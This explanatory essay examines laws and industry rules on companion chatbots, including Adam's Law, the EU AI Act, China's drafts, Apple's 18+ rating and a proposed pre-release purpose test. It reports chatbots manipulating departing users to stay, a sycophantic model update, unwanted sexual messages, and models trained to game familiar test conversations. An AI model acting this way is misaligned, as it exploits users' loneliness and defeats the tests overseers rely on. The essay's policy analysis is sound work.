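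Connecticut's SB 5, signed in May 2026, is the seventh state law on companion chatbots, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026). Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill Into Law* (2026) explains that operators must respond to expressions of self-harm, prevent replies that encourage harm, and disclose that a chatbot is AI if users could mistake it for a person. IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors* (2026) reports that the chatbot rules take effect on 1 January 2027 and cover almost any AI that simulates human conversation. This broad coverage avoids arguments about whether an assistant such as ChatGPT is a companion, but the law doesn't hold either kind of product to a stated purpose.

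#### Adam's Law

California's second companion law, SB 1119, regulates the relationship between user and chatbot, though mainly for children. The governor signed it on 10 September 2026. It is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the law, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

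From 1 July 2027, operators that admit under-18s must take reasonable measures to stop a companion from expressing romantic interest in them, discouraging breaks or claiming a special understanding of them. The bill text published by CalMatters (2026) also covers requests for purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". By default, children can use an operator's companions for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits. In 2023, people who used Character.AI on a given day spent an average of two hours on it, so the daily limit would have affected many of its younger users.

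Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that operators must either determine each user's age or give everyone the children's protections. A company that doesn't check ages therefore can't sell romance to adults either. A company that excludes children only has to meet the age-check requirement and publish a description of how it does so.

The law also has a rule for updates. Before releasing a "substantially modified" companion, meaning one whose functionality or performance has materially changed, an operator that admits children must assess the risks to them and reduce those it finds. If the assessment shows a higher risk, the operator needs an independent audit before release. (The audit requirement doesn't begin in full until 2029 for companions already on the market.)

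Replika's terms once allowed teenagers aged 13 and over to use the app with a parent's permission. If Adam's Law had applied in 2020, Luka would have had to assess its new model and its romantic features before teenagers could use them, and might have found the unwanted sexual messages then. Removing erotic roleplay in 2023 would probably have passed the assessment easily, because it reduced the risk to children and the assessment doesn't cover grief among adults.

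Adam's Law can be enforced by prosecutors, by a child who suffers actual harm, or by a parent on the child's behalf. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes that the other AI and privacy bills of that session left enforcement to public authorities. Private lawsuits help when a prosecutor has other priorities, but a family still has to prove that the violation caused the harm, which is difficult if the child was already in distress.

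### Europe and China

*AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU AI Act's disclosure rules were in effect by August 2026. Like the American notices, these disclosures tell people that they are talking to a machine. A separate ban, which has applied since February 2025, covers manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

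The ban applies to techniques that have this effect even if the company didn't intend it. This matters for companions because a model can learn to plead with departing users without anyone telling it to. Proving significant harm would be harder. The most effective farewell reply that De Freitas and colleagues tested kept people less than 90 seconds longer than a neutral one did. A regulator would have to show that such delays add up to significant harm over months, or choose a case where the harm is more obvious.

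The maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. If Luka qualified as one, its maximum fine would be about $2.5 million, based on the $35 million that Replika's paid features earned in 2022. That is less than the Italian authority's fine.

The AI Act requires a new assessment when a system's intended purpose changes, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring. Friendship and romance are not among the high-risk uses, so a company that turns a companion for friendship into one for romance would not normally need a new assessment.

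China's rules come closer to regulating what a company designs a companion to do, because they ban "replacing social interaction" as an objective. A December 2025 draft from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, also barred companies from obstructing users who wanted to leave, which would have applied directly to manipulative farewells. The draft also required companies to give notice before withdrawing a companion feature, which would have applied directly to closures like Soulmate's.

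A company can easily evade a ban on an objective by calling its objective entertainment or comfort and building the same product. The regulator would need the company's training targets and internal messages to show the real objective. Strict rules can also end relationships they were meant to make safer, as some users of Doubao's characters found.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

On 11 September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide internal records and explain how they make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm before and after release. It used its power to study an industry, which lets it demand answers from companies without accusing them of anything.

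The answers could reveal what outsiders can only guess at, such as how much weight OpenAI gave to usage when it approved its flattering update in April 2025, or why Character.AI recommended romantic characters to newcomers. But the order didn't require any company to change its product. It also left out Luka and Chai, although Chai's published method is one of the clearest examples of training for engagement.

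To make a company change its behaviour, the FTC would have to bring a case, most likely for deception. Such a case can hold a company to a claim it is still making, like a promise that an app treats anxiety. It works less well when the company announces a new purpose for its product. If a company advertises a chatbot as a study partner in January and openly relaunches it as a girlfriend in June, both descriptions may be accurate when users read them.

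### How medical and data law treat a new purpose

The American system for medical devices regulates a change of purpose much more directly. A manufacturer must make a new submission to the FDA before making a major change to the intended use of a cleared device. For example, a company whose software is cleared for insomnia can't start selling it for depression without a new submission, even if patients with depression like it.

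If a similar rule had covered companions, Luka would have needed approval before selling romance in 2020. The FDA can ask whether a treatment reduces symptoms, but people don't agree on what a good artificial relationship should achieve, so it is hard to say what evidence a regulator would have asked for. A company might have had to run a trial for every new kind of character, which few could have afforded if Woebot's experience is a guide.

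Device law also applies only if a company claims a medical use. Adam's Law partly closes this gap for children. It requires reasonable measures to stop a companion from trying to diagnose or treat a child, unless the companion is designed for that purpose and regulated by the FDA as a medical device. A company can't avoid this rule by describing a companion that acts as a therapist as a friend. Companions for adults can still offer comfort for the same distress without any test of whether they help.

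Under the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, a company must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and can't reuse it in a way incompatible with those purposes without a separate legal ground, such as consent. To decide whether a new purpose is compatible, the company must consider how it is connected to the original one, how sensitive the data is and how the reuse could affect people.

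In 2017, a user might have told Replika about her moods because Luka offered it as a tool for self-reflection. If Luka later used those entries to pick the moment when she was most likely to buy a romantic subscription, it would have trouble arguing that the purpose was the same. A data protection authority could order it to stop, and the user could go to court. Italy's data protection authority has already judged Luka's data collection by its stated purpose.

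However, the GDPR protects what users have already confided to a companion better than it protects the companion's character. It would not stop Luka from selling romance if the company did not use the old entries. A company can also list several purposes from the start, or ask for consent with a box that most people tick without reading.

### Apple's adult rating

App stores can act faster than legislatures because companies need their approval to reach phone users. On 2 November 2026 Apple announced that apps with dating or relationship features would get a minimum rating of 18+, including apps with a virtual companion that "engages a user in sexual or romantic content". According to Apple's *Siri AI is now open to all developers*, a page of notices for developers, all developers must declare by 12 January 2027 whether their apps have such features.

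Apple's 18+ rating applies even if romance is a small part of an app, and it could affect Replika and Character.AI, according to Tech Times UK's *Apple Cracks Down on AI Girlfriends and Boyfriends With Shock 18+ Rule* (2026). In July 2025, the App Store rated Grok suitable from age 12, although the app included Ani. Under the new rule, xAI would have had to make the whole assistant adults-only, remove Ani's romantic side or move the character to a separate app. The rule gives a company with many young users good reason not to add romance to a general product.

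But Apple generates the rating from developers' own answers, according to its *Age ratings values and definitions*, and developers have not always answered carefully. Deepsee.io's research, which Rijo cites, found 1,058 companion apps on Apple's store rated 4+, the lowest rating. Apple's rule also doesn't apply to websites or Google Play. Of 306 companion apps on both stores, 106 were open to minors on Google Play but rated 17+ on Apple's store.

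Apple's guideline 2.5.19, a less noticed rule, comes closer to restricting changes of purpose. It prohibits developers from misrepresenting an app during review and then changing it after approval, for example by adding features missing from the submitted version. Apple can remove the app and expel the developer. It wrote the guideline to catch disguised apps, such as those that turn out to make fake nude pictures. It is unclear whether Apple would apply it to a companion chatbot that gradually changes from a friend to a lover.

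The rule would be difficult to enforce against companions. The model and its instructions are on the company's servers, so a character can change overnight while the app on the phone stays the same. A developer can also comply by declaring a new romantic feature in its next submission. Apple takes a commission on subscriptions sold in apps, which gives it a reason to prefer labelling romantic features to removing them.

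### Promises from the company

Companies can also commit to rules of their own. According to WilmerHale, executives of leading AI companies met President Trump in late September 2026 and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation over government oversight. How much that approach helps companion users depends on what happens when a company breaks its own rules.

OpenAI's Model Spec is the best-known set of such rules. On 29 October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explained that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The company also removed much of the detailed guidance on style.

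Broad values can cover unforeseen situations. A chatbot that begs users to stay is hard to reconcile with human agency, even if no rule mentions farewells. But detailed rules are easier to check, because people who disagree on whether a reply shows care can still agree on whether it contains a banned phrase. The five values also don't settle whether ChatGPT should be anyone's romantic partner, since faithfulness to what a user wants could support it and harm minimisation could count against it.

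OpenAI alone decides whether a model meets the Spec, and it can rewrite the document at any time. Publishing the Spec still helps, because critics can point to any difference between the rules and a model's behaviour, as they could after the April 2025 update that made the model flatter users. A state could also use a published promise as evidence of deception.

Promises of notice could be much more precise. Altman's "plenty of notice" for GPT-4o turned out to be 15 days, and nobody could say he had broken his promise because he had never specified a number of days. If the subscription contract had promised 90 days and a refund of any unused period, subscribers would have had an enforceable claim. Notice would also have to cover changes to prompts and filters.

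Access to old models is harder to promise, especially for a company that rents its model from another developer. Such a company could promise to choose suppliers that give long notice before retiring a model, or to let users export their companion's character description and memories, though neither would preserve the companion exactly.

#### Public-benefit ownership

A public benefit corporation must balance its shareholders' interests against a public purpose in its charter. Flourish, whose chatbot never pressured people to stay, belongs to one. But Inflection was also one, and it still shifted its focus from its chatbot Pi to business customers. OpenAI's commercial arm became one in October 2025, the same month Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica.

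The charters of public benefit corporations usually describe a purpose broad enough to allow almost any product. In Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, only shareholders with a sizeable stake can sue to enforce the balance between profit and that purpose, so users can't. This legal form helps managers who want to turn down profitable features by giving them permission to do so, but it does little to make other managers turn them down.

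### Testing for the purpose before release

All these controls depend on somebody noticing that the product has changed, and the company is in the best position to notice. Most developers test a new version for errors and dangerous replies before release. A test of purpose would also check whether the new version serves the product's stated purpose.

The company would first have to write down the purpose specifically enough to test whether a product meets it. "Supporting your well-being" is too vague, but "helping people who live alone keep in touch with friends and family" would do. It could then write test scenarios in which a good companion and a merely absorbing one would behave differently, such as a user mentioning a dinner invitation late in a long chat. De Freitas and colleagues tested farewells with 200 simulated conversations per app, so small companies could run a check of this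 kind.

Somebody must also be able to stop a release. OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about the flattering update, and the company overruled them. That would have been much harder if the model had also failed a sycophancy test with a fixed passing score.

#### Limits on optimising for engagement

A company can keep measuring engagement without rewarding every extra minute. It could leave out of the training data everything that follows a user's goodbye, so that training doesn't reward the model for delaying the departure. It could also cap the daily minutes it counts for each user. Suppose one version of the chatbot keeps two users for 30 minutes a day each, while another keeps one for 10 minutes and the other for three hours. The second version has the higher average, 95 minutes to 30. With a cap of 30 minutes per user, the first version has the higher average, 30 minutes to 20.

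A cap on the conversation time the company counts as success doesn't stop a user from having a three-hour conversation. Such a cap suits adults better than the fixed time limits that Adam's Law sets for children. It would work only if it also applied to staff bonuses and product decisions, since otherwise the company would find other ways to pursue the extra hours.

#### Measuring something other than use

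If a companion is supposed to reduce loneliness, the company could test whether it does by giving random groups of consenting new users different versions and asking them about loneliness and contact with other people before they start and a month later. It would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a small difference, a tenth of a standard deviation. Character.AI could have recruited them easily, but Soulmate had only a few thousand users altogether.

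Such a trial takes weeks, and the people who answer the second questionnaire may differ from those who don't. Companies that release updates every few days would need a quick test before each release and a slower one for major versions. Even imperfect data on loneliness would be more relevant to the stated purpose than retention, which a companion can raise by making people lonelier.

### A release rule at work

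In this invented example, a company sells a companion chatbot meant to help people who live alone keep in touch with friends and family. The company tests two candidates to replace the current version, running 500 simulated conversations with each. In each conversation, the user mentions a plan to see someone or tries to leave, and independent raters decide whether the reply supports the user. A version passes only if its share of supportive replies is above 85% even at the low end of the margin of error. The company releases the passing version with the highest retention.

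| Version | Users still active after 30 days | Supportive replies | Margin of error | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current | 20% | 92% | 89.6–94.4% | Passes |
| Candidate A | 24% | 81% | 77.6–84.4% | Fails |
| Candidate B | 22% | 91% | 88.5–93.5% | Passes and is released |

Candidate A keeps the most users, but the release rule excludes it because no gain in retention can make up for failing the test of purpose. A company that weighed the two results against each other, for example by adding the relative changes, might well release it, since its retention is 20% higher than the current version's and its share of supportive replies is only 12% lower. The company can still improve retention under the rule, as it does with candidate B.

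If 100,000 people join each month, releasing candidate B instead of A means 2,000 fewer of them still use the companion after 30 days. If 5% of those would have paid $10 a month, the company gives up $1,000 a month in subscriptions from each month's new users. It would give up more if it also sold adverts. The retention figures come from trials with new users, and a more careful company would run the simulated conversations first, so that candidate A never reached real users.

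The rule catches only problems that the test conversations cover. Candidate B might support every dinner plan and still flirt with people who don't want it. Developers could also train a model to do well on familiar test conversations, so someone outside the company should write new ones for each release. WilmerHale reports that California has joined Connecticut and Virginia in recognising independent organisations that verify AI systems. These organisations could run tests of purpose if a law or contract required them to.

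### Objections to fixing a purpose

A companion's purpose can change for good reasons. A rule that held Luka to its first idea for Replika, which was a copy of the user, would have been bad for the lonely people who wanted a friend. Companies also learn that a purpose was mistaken, as the founder of Yara AI did.

This is a good argument against forbidding changes, but a much weaker one against controlling how companies make them. A company could announce the new purpose, test the product against it and ask existing users whether they want to switch. Luka's idea of a separate dating app, Blush, was sound in this respect, although the company also kept selling romance in Replika.

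Many adults want romance, and a regulator or designer may be too quick to treat it as a defect. Romantic and adult companion apps earned $162.8 million in the first half of 2026, according to Rijo, and some Replika users said their chatbot romances had helped them. Holding a product to its stated purpose doesn't require disapproving of romance. A company can state that it sells an artificial girlfriend, check that its customers are adults and make the product well. The objection that many adults want romance does apply to rules that accept only respectable purposes, such as education or health, but it doesn't excuse sexual messages to people who never asked for them.

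Freezing a model can also preserve its faults. Users asked OpenAI to keep GPT-4o, but OpenAI wanted its successor to encourage less emotional reliance. A promise to keep every old model unchanged would stop a company from correcting one that encouraged self-harm. The company can reserve the right to make safety corrections, but this doesn't help much if the warmth users love comes from the same habits as the flattery that harms them. A clear purpose at least gives the company a reason to choose one over the other. If the purpose is to support people's well-being, the company should correct the fault even if users miss the old behaviour.

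Vague purposes are a more serious problem for this approach. A company that must keep to what it says has a reason to say as little as possible. Character.AI and the companions that promised only friendship had more freedom than Woebot because their stated purposes were vaguer.

Regulators could reduce this advantage by examining a company's adverts and what it charges for, as well as its general description. The EU's definition of intended purpose partly does this. Regulators could also require a company that names no purpose to meet the strictest tests for every use it promotes. That would discourage vague descriptions, but regulators would still have to find out what the company had trained the model to do.
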